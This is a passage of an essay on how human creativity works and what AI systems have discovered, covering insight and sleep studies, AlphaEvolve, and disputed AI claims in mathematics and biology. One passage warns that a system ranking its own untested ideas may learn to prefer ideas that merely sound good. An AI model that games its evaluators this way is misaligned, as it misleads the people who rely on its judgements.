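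The more basic limitation is that searching a network can only find concepts that are already in it, as *ice* was. Network theories do little to explain where a concept comes from when nobody has had it before.

### Guessing and keeping what works

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works like natural selection. The mind produces variations, a selection process tests them, and memory keeps those that pass. To solve the puzzle, a person might think of *coffee*, *board*, *cold* and *ice*, try each with all three words, and keep the one that fits. AI researchers build programs that follow the same outline and call the method generate-and-test.

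Campbell called the variation "blind", meaning that the thinker produces variations without knowing which will work. People often misread "blind" as "random", but blind variation can be systematic. A radar beam, for example, sweeps the sky in a regular pattern that doesn't depend on where the aeroplane is.

Researchers have argued ever since about how blind the variation is. Dean Keith Simonton, Campbell's best-known defender, treats blindness as a matter of degree. In his 2013 version, an idea has a probability *p* of occurring to the person, a usefulness *u*, and a value *v* for how far the person already knows that it is useful, all between 0 and 1. The idea is "sighted" to the degree *p* × *u* × *v*, and creative to the degree (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*). A fully useful idea (*u* = 1) scores 0.81 for sightedness and 0.01 for creativity if *p* and *v* are both 0.9, and the reverse if both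 are 0.1.

Simonton defines a creative idea as one that the person was unlikely to have and did not know to be good. Under his definitions, highly creative ideas have to be mostly blind, so the formula is not evidence about what brains do.

The evidence is mostly historical. Simonton points out that the people who produce the most successful works also tend to produce the most failures, as one would expect if they could not tell in advance which would succeed. But hard work or good opportunities could explain that too. He also argued that Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* do not move steadily towards the finished painting. The psychologist Robert Weisberg interpreted the same sketches differently, emphasising that the basic composition was there almost from the start, which suggests that Picasso was developing a plan.

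Variation cannot be blind in any strong sense, at least for this puzzle. Someone trying 20,000 words in random order, one a second, would take nearly three hours on average to reach *ice*. Ovando-Tellez and colleagues gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, and a random guesser would succeed in that time about once in 700 attempts. Simonton would not disagree, since he allows that variation can be partly sighted. But then finding the answer depends mostly on whatever narrows 20,000 candidates to a handful, and calling that process "variation" does not explain how it works.

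Selection has the same problem, though it is hard to see in the puzzle because anyone can check *ice cream*, *ice skate* and *ice water* in a second or two. Someone with a new theory of physics may have to wait years to find out whether it is right, and Campbell's account does not explain how they decide the idea is worth those years.

### The moment of insight

Psychologists who study insight have observed that people often get stuck because they misinterpret the problem. Someone working on the puzzle may take *cream* to be a food and look for other foods. Once they see *cream* as the second half of a phrase, the answer is suddenly obvious. Researchers call this shift representational change.

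Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, tried to see it happen. They used fMRI to scan 31 people looking at 120 black-and-white images of ordinary objects, such as a dog or a doorknob. The contrast was so high that the images looked at first like meaningless blotches. Participants pressed a button when they recognised the object, then rated how sudden the solution was, how good it felt and how certain they were. The researchers added up these ratings to measure insight.

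The researchers compared brain activity half a second after the image appeared with activity at the button press. In two visual regions, the pattern changed more when people reported stronger insight. It also came to reflect the object's meaning more closely. To test this, they used two artificial neural networks, one trained on images and one on text, to estimate how similar the 120 objects were to one another. After the solution, similarities among the brain patterns matched those estimates better, and the improvement was larger with stronger insight. The amygdala and hippocampus, which contribute to emotion and memory, were also more active. Five days later, people were more likely to remember solutions that had come with strong insight than with weak insight (odds ratio 2.1).

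This is good evidence that insight involves more than a pleasant feeling. But the effects in visual cortex were tiny, with coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01 for the change in pattern, and the researchers could detect them partly because they had nearly 20,000 measurements. The later measurement also came when people had the answer, so the change could be either a cause of the solution or a result of it. The experiment does not show what made the representation change at that moment, or why it changed to *dog* and not to something wrong.

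Strong insight accompanied about 65% of correct solutions, but also about 40% of incorrect ones. A strong "aha" therefore raises the odds that an answer is right by a factor of about 1.6, which is useful but far from proof.

Recognising a dog is also a rather limited kind of creativity, because the person already has the concept and the dog is in the picture. Becker and colleagues found that people who reported strong insight with the pictures also tended to report it with anagrams (a correlation of 0.63), so the experience carries over to verbal problems. This does not show whether the same process lies behind a scientific discovery.

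### Sleeping on a problem

Some experimental evidence supports the common belief that sleep helps people solve problems. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) describes a number task in which about 20% of people normally discover a hidden shortcut. A night of sleep tripled that figure. Two later studies investigated which stage of sleep is responsible and reached different conclusions.

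*Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of number task. People saw strings of eight digits and worked through them step by step using two simple rules. Nobody told them that the second result was always the final answer. People who noticed this cut their time per string from about 13 seconds to 4. After 60 strings, everyone rested for 20 minutes in a dark room, holding a light cup that would fall and wake them if they dozed off, a method Thomas Edison supposedly used. They then worked through another 270 strings.

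Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, copied the earlier study's nap, including the cup, but changed the task. People learned to press one of two buttons according to which way a cloud of dots was moving, which was sometimes very hard to see. After 350 trials the colour of the dots also began to predict the right button, but the researchers didn't tell them this. The researchers had preregistered their prediction that N1, the lightest stage of sleep, would help, as it had in the earlier study.

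| State during the nap | Found the rule: Lacaux and colleagues | Found the rule: Löwe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Awake throughout | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Light sleep only (N1) | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Deeper sleep (N2) | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

These figures conflict. The odds of finding the rule were 30 times lower after deeper sleep than after light sleep in the number task, but 3.4 times higher in the dot task. Even with such small groups, by a rough calculation, the probability of so large a disagreement arising by chance is well below one in a thousand.

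Deeper sleep may still not be the right answer. Löwe and colleagues found a significant difference between N2 and staying awake (P = 0.038), but not between N2 and N1 (P = 0.1). They also report a Bayes factor of about 25 for N2 being better than N1, which sounds like much stronger evidence. But their factor for the opposite ordering is 0.04, the inverse of 25, so the test seems to compare only the two directions and leave out the possibility of no difference.

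Both results could be correct, because the tasks differed. Lacaux and colleagues taught people the rules, and the shortcut was there from the start, whereas Löwe and colleagues let people learn by trial and error and introduced the colour rule late. Perhaps different stages of sleep help with different kinds of rule, but Löwe and colleagues say the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Neither team randomly assigned people to a stage of sleep, so people who drift into light sleep and stay there may differ from the rest in some other way. The evidence doesn't establish which stage of sleep helps people have ideas.

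Löwe and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, based on a comparison between sleep and the training of artificial networks. Some neuroscientists think that sleep broadly weakens connections between brain cells. Machine-learning engineers do something similar to artificial networks, called regularisation, to stop them from fitting noise. Members of the team had earlier found that simple regularised networks first suppress a feature that seems irrelevant, such as colour, and then suddenly start using it. This comes closer to a mechanism than most work on insight, because researchers have built these networks and reproduced the delay and suddenness of insight. But they supplied colour as one of the network's inputs, and learning that an existing input is useful is much easier than thinking of something new. The link to sleep is also speculative.

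*REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (Bieth, Decat and colleagues, 2026) measured this restructuring separately from whether people solved the problem. The problem was a riddle: how can Zoe throw a stone and have it land in the sky? She is playing hopscotch, and French children call the last part of the diagram the sky. Before and after a 90-minute break, people rated how closely related the words were in each of the 190 pairs that can be made from 20 words connected with the riddle.

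After REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, people rated distantly related words as closer than people who had stayed awake did. Strong associations that didn't help with the riddle became weaker. These are the kinds of changes that would help someone with a steep memory think of *ice*. But the effect was very small, explaining about 0.2% of the variation in how much the ratings changed, and it did not visibly help people solve the riddle. Of those who had not already solved it, 5 of 44 did so after REM sleep, 1 of 20 after other sleep and 4 of 20 after staying awake. With only ten solvers, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that restructuring leads to solutions.

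Even if sleep does weaken strong associations and strengthen weak ones, nobody has explained what favours the useful weak ones over the rest, which are nearly all of them. A night's sleep that strengthened the link between *cream* and *ice* might equally strengthen the link between *cream* and *ladder*.

### Recombining memories

The account that comes closest to describing steps concerns the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. When a rat runs along a track, cells in its hippocampus fire in sequence, each at a particular place. When the rat rests, the same cells often fire again in the same order, but much faster. Neuroscientists call this replay, though it does not always repeat what happened. In a 2015 experiment that Demis Hassabis co-wrote, rats saw food in a corridor that they could not enter. While the rats rested, their cells fired in sequences that resembled those produced later, when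 the rats ran down the corridor.

People seem to do something similar. In a study published in 2019, Yunzhe Liu and colleagues taught people a rule for unscrambling pictures, then showed them pictures in a scrambled order. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and can follow events within hundredths of a second. While people rested, their brains replayed the pictures in the unscrambled order rather than the order they had seen.

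In *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* (2023), Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues had people work out how a set of building blocks could fit together to make a silhouette. fMRI showed activity in the hippocampus and frontal cortex that reflected how the blocks related to one another. MEG showed rapid sequences in which the brain seemed to put blocks together, each sequence amounting to a guess at the arrangement. The sequences moved from predictable blocks to uncertain ones and gradually converged on the correct arrangement.

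This result is impressive because it describes both what a candidate is, a sequence of known elements in a particular relation, and how candidates change as a person gets closer to the answer. If brains solve word puzzles in the same way, they might try joining *ice* to *cream*, then to *skate*, then to *water*.

But the word *ice* is not in the puzzle, so the solver has to find it. In the block experiment, people had all the pieces and a silhouette of the finished object. An inventor may not even know what the finished object will look like. Finding a new element is also hard to study, because researchers detect replay by first training a program to recognise the brain's response to each known item, so they can see only known items, though possibly in a new order.

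It is also unclear how much replay contributes to the benefits of sleep. Löwe and colleagues mention it as a possible cause of insight, but they point out that if the sleeping brain had assembled the solution, people should know it when they wake up. In the number task, people who found the rule after the break took another 94 trials on average to do so. *REM refines and rescues memory representations*, a theoretical paper from 2025, proposes instead that REM sleep repeatedly strengthens signal over noise and so brings out connections between memories. In one experiment it describes, researchers played sounds to sleeping people who had learned to associate them with faces. When the sounds came during REM sleep, people later recognised more of the faces, but they also mistook new faces for ones they had seen. Although these were mistakes, the paper treats them as generalisation, which could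 be a first step towards a new idea.

### What a mechanism would have to explain

An account that could explain how people invent, or guide someone building a machine that invents the same way, would need to cover at least four things.

One is how *candidates form*. Network search and replay both say something about this, provided that the elements already exist.

It would also have to explain how people *recognise a promising idea before they can prove it*. This may be the most important part for invention, because testing is often slow and expensive, and someone who pursued every idea would never finish. The feeling of insight is an obvious candidate for how people do this, but by Becker and colleagues' figures it improves the odds only modestly, and nobody knows how the brain computes it.

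Almost none of these experiments show how people *choose a problem*, because the experimenter chooses it for them. The hidden-rule tasks come closest, since nobody told people there was anything to find, but people only had to notice a faster way of doing what they were already doing. Somebody deciding to look for the structure of DNA has to judge that the answer would matter, that it is within reach and that others have missed it.

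Finally, a mechanism would have to explain how concepts themselves change, as Kekulé's idea of a molecule did. Bieth and colleagues measured changes in how closely people related 20 words, but the researchers chose the words and kept the same list throughout.

Existing accounts explain less of invention than the *ice* puzzle might suggest, because the puzzle supplies the problem, requires no new concept and lets people check an answer in seconds. Only the formation of candidate answers is left to explain, and the accounts don't fully explain even that. Researchers have good reason to use such tasks, since they need many short trials with answers they can score, but as a result most of the evidence is about the part of invention that people already understand best.

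### Would more data be enough?

Better scanners and more recordings may not be enough to reveal the steps. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a version of this problem in 2017, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered early home computers, as if it were a brain. They treated the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its behaviours.

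Jonas and Kording had far better data on the chip than any neuroscientist has on a brain, including a complete wiring diagram and the exact state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They then applied standard methods, starting with a lesion study in which they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and have nothing to do with any particular game, but a careless researcher might conclude from the lesion study that one of them was specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and for groups whose activity rose and fell together. They found plenty of structure, but little that would have helped them understand how the chip works.

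These methods are similar to the ones behind most findings about creativity and the brain. If they fail on a chip even with perfect data, scanning more people's brains at higher resolution while they name uses for a brick may not reveal the steps that produce a new idea either.

A chip differs from a brain in ways that make these methods look worse than they are. Removing a single transistor can stop a chip from working, whereas brains lose cells all the time and keep working. Running three whole games is also a poor experiment. A competent psychologist would change one small thing at a time, such as the numbers the chip has to add, and see what else changed. Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to test their methods on systems that people already understand, and to develop better theories. They did not conclude that brains are beyond understanding.

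These replies refute the claim that neuroscience cannot discover procedures. But the successes have tended to come where researchers already had a good idea of the procedure. Earlier work on replay gave Schwartenbeck and colleagues reason to look for sequences of blocks, and the theorists who explained the circuit that steers the eyes also began with a clear idea of its task. Nobody has a comparably precise proposal for how people choose problems or change their concepts, so it is hard to say which data to collect.

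The table sorts the evidence on each part of the process by how far it can be trusted.

| Part of the process | Established | Suggestive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching memory | People tend to exhaust one meaning before moving to another | Creative people depart from this pattern in particular ways | How the search avoids obvious wrong answers |
| Variation and selection | People reject many of the ideas they have | Creators often cannot tell which works will succeed | What narrows the candidates to a few |
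| Insight | Sudden solutions are more often right, and people remember them better | Activity in visual cortex changes more with stronger insight | What triggers the change |
| Sleep | People can discover a hidden rule long after a break | Sleep raises the chance of discovering it | Which stage helps, and how |
| Recombination | Resting brains replay past experience | Replay assembles known elements into possible solutions | Where an element comes from when nobody supplies it |
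| Judging an idea before proof | The feeling of insight can accompany wrong answers | The feeling carries some information | How the brain estimates promise |
| Choosing a problem | Nothing specific | People sometimes find better methods without being asked to look | How people decide what is worth working on |
| Changing concepts | People can revise how they understand a problem | REM sleep slightly changes how people relate words | How a brain forms a concept that nobody has had before |

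## What have AI systems invented so far?

AI systems have found a faster way to multiply small matrices, proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and designed proteins that work in the laboratory. People posed almost all of these problems, and most had answers that a computer or an experiment could check. AI has done worse at open-ended research, where it is harder to tell whether an answer is good. Language models also do well on creativity tests, but that is weaker evidence of inventiveness.

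### Scores on creativity tests

The largest comparison with people used the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as unrelated in meaning as possible and scores them by semantic distance. Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several language models with about 100,000 people in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026). GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model, and the top tenth were even further ahead.

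If people's scores follow a bell curve, the average score of the top half falls at about the 79th percentile. So the best model did better than at least half of the people and worse than at least a fifth of them. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and newer models may well do better.

The test probably favours language models. Semantic distance depends on the contexts in which words occur, which language models also learn from. A model could do well because it has learned which words seldom appear together.

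Results are similar on the alternate uses task (AUT), although its value as a measure of inventiveness is doubtful even in people. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) compared 14 models with people on this task. The models did better than the average person, but only 0.28% of their answers reached the top 10% of the human benchmark.

Both findings make sense if a model's answers are good but very similar to one another. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's average score is 0.3 standard deviations above people's. About 16% of its answers would score as high as the top tenth of people's answers if they varied as much as people's do, but only about 0.3% would if they varied 35% as much.

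Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett measured the variation directly in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025). They gave the same creativity tests to a group of language models and a group of people, and the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. The difference remained after they allowed for similarities between related models and for the way models structure their answers. They caution that results on a few tests don't prove that models are this uniform on every creative task.

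A larger study suggests the problem is fairly general. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) recounts how Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models a wide range of open-ended prompts. Each model tended to repeat itself, and answers from different models also strongly resembled one another. One likely reason is that companies build models with similar designs and train them with similar methods on overlapping collections of web text.

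Prompts meant to move models away from obvious solutions help only partly. In *IDEAFix* (2026), such prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models kept proposing similar things, mostly digital products and other technology. This matters because an inventor needs one exceptional idea, and asking a model many times is not much help in finding it if the answers keep repeating.

### Ideas for research

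Coming up with research ideas is closer to invention than listing uses for a brick. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 experts in language technology and an AI agent write research project ideas on the same seven topics. Another language model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who had written them, and 79 experts scored them. On average, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

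*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the agent looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. A language model picked the better idea in each pair, and ideas with similar records met in the next round. Si and colleagues found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or one in 20, were distinct.

The novelty scores were for untested proposals. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from the agent. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

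After the experiments, the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas. Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the effectiveness ratings were 4.13 for the AI ideas and 4.78 for the human ideas, though that difference was not statistically significant.

The AI ideas also lost 1.05 points for novelty, while the human ideas lost 0.01. Carrying out an idea does not make it less new, so presumably reviewers looked harder once they had a paper and results in front of them. If so, the first study partly measured how novel the ideas sounded.

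This is a problem for any system that ranks its own ideas before testing them, since it may learn to prefer ideas that merely sound good. Using a language model as the judge is unlikely to solve it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do.

Agents can now carry out research as well as propose it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But the people who wrote the original papers graded the agents' work on both questions and rejected it because it made no substantial progress.

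Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew which work was their own, so they may have judged a different approach too harshly. They also understood the questions better than any outside reviewer would. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one company's model.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

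AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works only on tasks where a program can score each candidate solution, so it avoids the problem of judging unfinished ideas. It is a clear example of generate-and-test.

1. People supply a starting program and a scorer. The scorer is a second program that runs each candidate and returns one or more numbers for how well it did.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt along with their scores. A language model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the code.
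3. The scorer runs the changed program. If the program fails, AlphaEvolve discards it.
4. If the program does well, or differs usefully from those already in the database, AlphaEvolve keeps it. Then it returns to the second step and repeats the cycle many times.

AlphaEvolve keeps the programs in the database, called the population, in several partly separate groups so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. The examples in the prompt also change every round. Both features counteract a language model's tendency to keep giving the same answer.

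The scorer helps because it lets the system keep partial progress. Suppose an improvement needs five changes, and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of proposing each one. The chance of proposing all five at once is 1 in 3.2 million. But if each change raises the score, the model needs about 20 attempts per change, or 100 in all. The scorer doesn't help in this way if the first four changes are useless without the fifth.

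One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

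The language model improved a program that searched for the 48 multiplications, rather than writing them down itself. The program scored higher for finding methods with fewer multiplications and for finding them reliably. Anyone can confirm the result by working through the algebra. The saving is small for one pair of 4-by-4 matrices, but it compounds when a program divides larger matrices into blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the new method uses about 10% fewer multiplications than repeating Strassen's method.

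### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics suits this kind of search because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A proof that passes is correct for the statement as written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means.

The fairest way to measure success is to test a system on a list of problems that outsiders fix in advance, because then the failures count too. The research organisation Epoch AI has such a list, FrontierMath Erdős, with 68 open problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) on a fixed budget, and reportedly five (7%) over all attempts. Even two is impressive, because nobody had solved these problems before, but the model failed on most of the list.

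OpenAI has claimed far more for a newer, unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, covering 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from one agent responding to one prompt, with an average of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro standards.

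The success rate appears to be roughly 9% (372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems). This is imprecise because a group can contain several results, and some results are only partial progress. The rate also depends on how hard the problems were, and OpenAI chose them.

Some of the results seem important. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would deserve an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs. Mathematicians will have to check the others by hand, which will take a while with more than 700 papers.

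#### The Navier–Stokes claim

A month earlier, OpenAI made its most famous claim, that its agents had found a "blowup" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In a blowup, a smooth flow would break down and part of the fluid would move infinitely fast. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to anyone who can settle whether this can happen in three dimensions. OpenAI's blowup involves a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize*. The flow needs a smooth push from outside, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, but the official statement of the problem allows for that.

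The effort took about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about the problem and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took part and that the effort cost millions of dollars.

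OpenAI started work because it had heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that the rumours concerned two mathematicians, Buckmaster and Alpöge. They had found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity and are a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Even a vague rumour is a useful hint, though, since it suggests a solution is within reach.

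Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. But in October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the theorem is probably true, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer didn't check the proof that people can read, and mathematicians still have to check it themselves.

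#### Claims made since October

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Computer scientists widely believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assume it. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose it in 1999, are now helping to check the disproof. Another result settles the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, in every dimension. The third concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, and OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examines it.

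In November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but cannot be calculated efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed three independent checking programs, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. In early December Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described this result and the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis as claims.

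OpenAI also returned to matrix multiplication. The work needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as about *n*³ with the textbook method and about *n*^2.81 with Strassen's. OpenAI claims that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25, while the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that it is 2. They can't both be right if they mean the same kind of calculation.

Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, also noticed that one step in that paper's argument appears to prove that checking a list for repeats takes a number of logic gates that grows faster than the list. Computer scientists had been trying to prove something like this about general circuits since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir doesn't know whether anyone there had noticed it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Nobody had fully verified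 the step by early December.

If the step holds up, the model found an important theorem that nobody had asked it for, but people had to recognise its importance. The model may in some sense have recognised it too and not said so, since its task was to prove something about matrices. Either way, finding a result is a different ability from seeing why it matters.

Selection may bias all this evidence, because the companies usually choose which problems to try and which results to publish, and sometimes who reads them first. OpenAI's own advisory panel of mathematicians warned that hand-picked first readers lend their reputation to a result and may not be a fair sample of experts. It asked AI companies to say how they select their problems.

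### Discoveries in biology

Claims in biology take longer to settle than mathematical proofs, which software can check. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system has a row of repeated DNA sequences, rather like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed repeated sequences next to an unusual enzyme, decided that they were part of an unknown system, and wrote a report for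 the scientists, who then did the laboratory work.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that an ordinary search program sorts sequences by features people specified beforehand, so it misses any they did not think of. Claude found one such feature, a tandem repeat array, by reading the DNA. The team's experiments show that infected bacteria produce a lot of RNA from the repeats, in separate units. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

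Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his group had already made the discovery. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had worked on it for four years and had shared its research with Claude. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took the work and doesn't claim that it did so deliberately. He says that information about his research may have got into Claude's training, or that Anthropic's scientists may have guided the search more than the company's description suggests. He finds the second explanation more plausible.

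Yoon and colleagues say the session record shows Claude examining the sequences and recognising the repeats, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that Claude did not simply recall the answer. Training on related material could still have helped by making Claude more likely to find such a pattern interesting.

Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six people who wrote the Anthropic paper are senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is good at finding rare items in large amounts of data and much less good at imaginative breakthroughs. Even so, choosing 20 leads from 200,000 takes some judgement about what is interesting, and Claude seems to have made much of that judgement itself.

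The enzyme system is a discovery, not an invention, because it already existed in nature. Designing a new protein is closer to invention. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets, with little human help after the first prompt. Overall, more than 20% of the designs worked, though the success rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, but the results are Anthropic's own and have not been peer reviewed. Protein designers already use most of the targets to compare their methods.

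### Do models only interpolate?

A common objection is that language models interpolate, or fill in gaps between ideas people have already had. A model learns to predict human text, so it should favour ideas that resemble those in the text. On this view, models can rearrange existing ideas but can't go beyond them.

In the strict mathematical sense, interpolating means producing a point that lies between known points. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that this almost never happens with data that have more than about 100 dimensions, because a new example nearly always falls outside the region that the old ones enclose. LeCun is a prominent sceptic about language models, so he had no motive to defend them. Critics usually use the word more loosely, and whether they are right depends on what they mean by it.

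The table shows who chose each problem, how the answer has been checked so far, and which of Boden's kinds of creativity (combining, exploring or transforming) the result fits best. The last column is a matter of judgement.

| Case | Who chose the problem | What checked the answer | Kind of creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas (Si and colleagues) | People chose the topics; the agent chose the ideas | Expert reviewers, then experiments | Mostly combining |
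| Unpublished AI papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | The researchers who wrote the papers | The same researchers, who rejected the answers | None shown |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | People | A scoring program and ordinary algebra | Exploring |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Epoch | Epoch | Exploring |
| The 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | Lean, for many of them | Mostly exploring |
| Navier–Stokes | The Clay Institute posed it; OpenAI picked it | Lean, with outside study of the written proof continuing | Exploring |
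| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Computer scientists posed it in 1999 | Lean, with an expert review under way | Exploring, perhaps transforming |
| Enzyme system | People chose the enzyme family; an agent chose the lead | Anthropic's own laboratory | Exploring |
| Protein designs | Anthropic chose the targets | Two outside laboratories | Exploring |

AI models can do more than repeat what people already know. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications by a route nobody had published, and the result is easy to check. The accusations about unpublished work matter because a model that had seen Buckmaster's or Mestre's results would deserve less credit for its own. But leaks are a poor explanation for hundreds of results across many fields of mathematics, since that would require hundreds of unpublished proofs to exist already.

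Critics who say that models reduce the variety of ideas have good evidence, at least for brainstorming. Competing companies that ask a language model for product ideas will probably get similar lists. But low variety across many people or attempts doesn't rule out a discovery, which needs only one answer that nobody had before. A scorer or proof checker can also easily reject a thousand similar failures.

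The most serious version of the objection is that models work within concepts people gave them. Most of the entries in the table support this. Solving Navier–Stokes, for example, took a new flow, but the equations, the question and the idea of a blowup were all decades old. However, most human mathematics would also count as exploring existing concepts.

The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to classify. If the disproof is correct, computer scientists will have to give up an assumption behind hundreds of papers, much as Kekulé had to give one up to explain benzene. But they had written the hypothesis down and knew it might be false, whereas Kekulé first had to realise that there was an assumption to question.

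The November results may contain a better candidate for transformation. Root.cz reports that several of them share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. It suggests that AI is creating general tools as well as solving individual problems. If mathematicians start using the framework on their own problems, that will be strong evidence against the objection. They first have to understand the papers, which are long and hard to follow, and work out how much of the framework was already in earlier human work.

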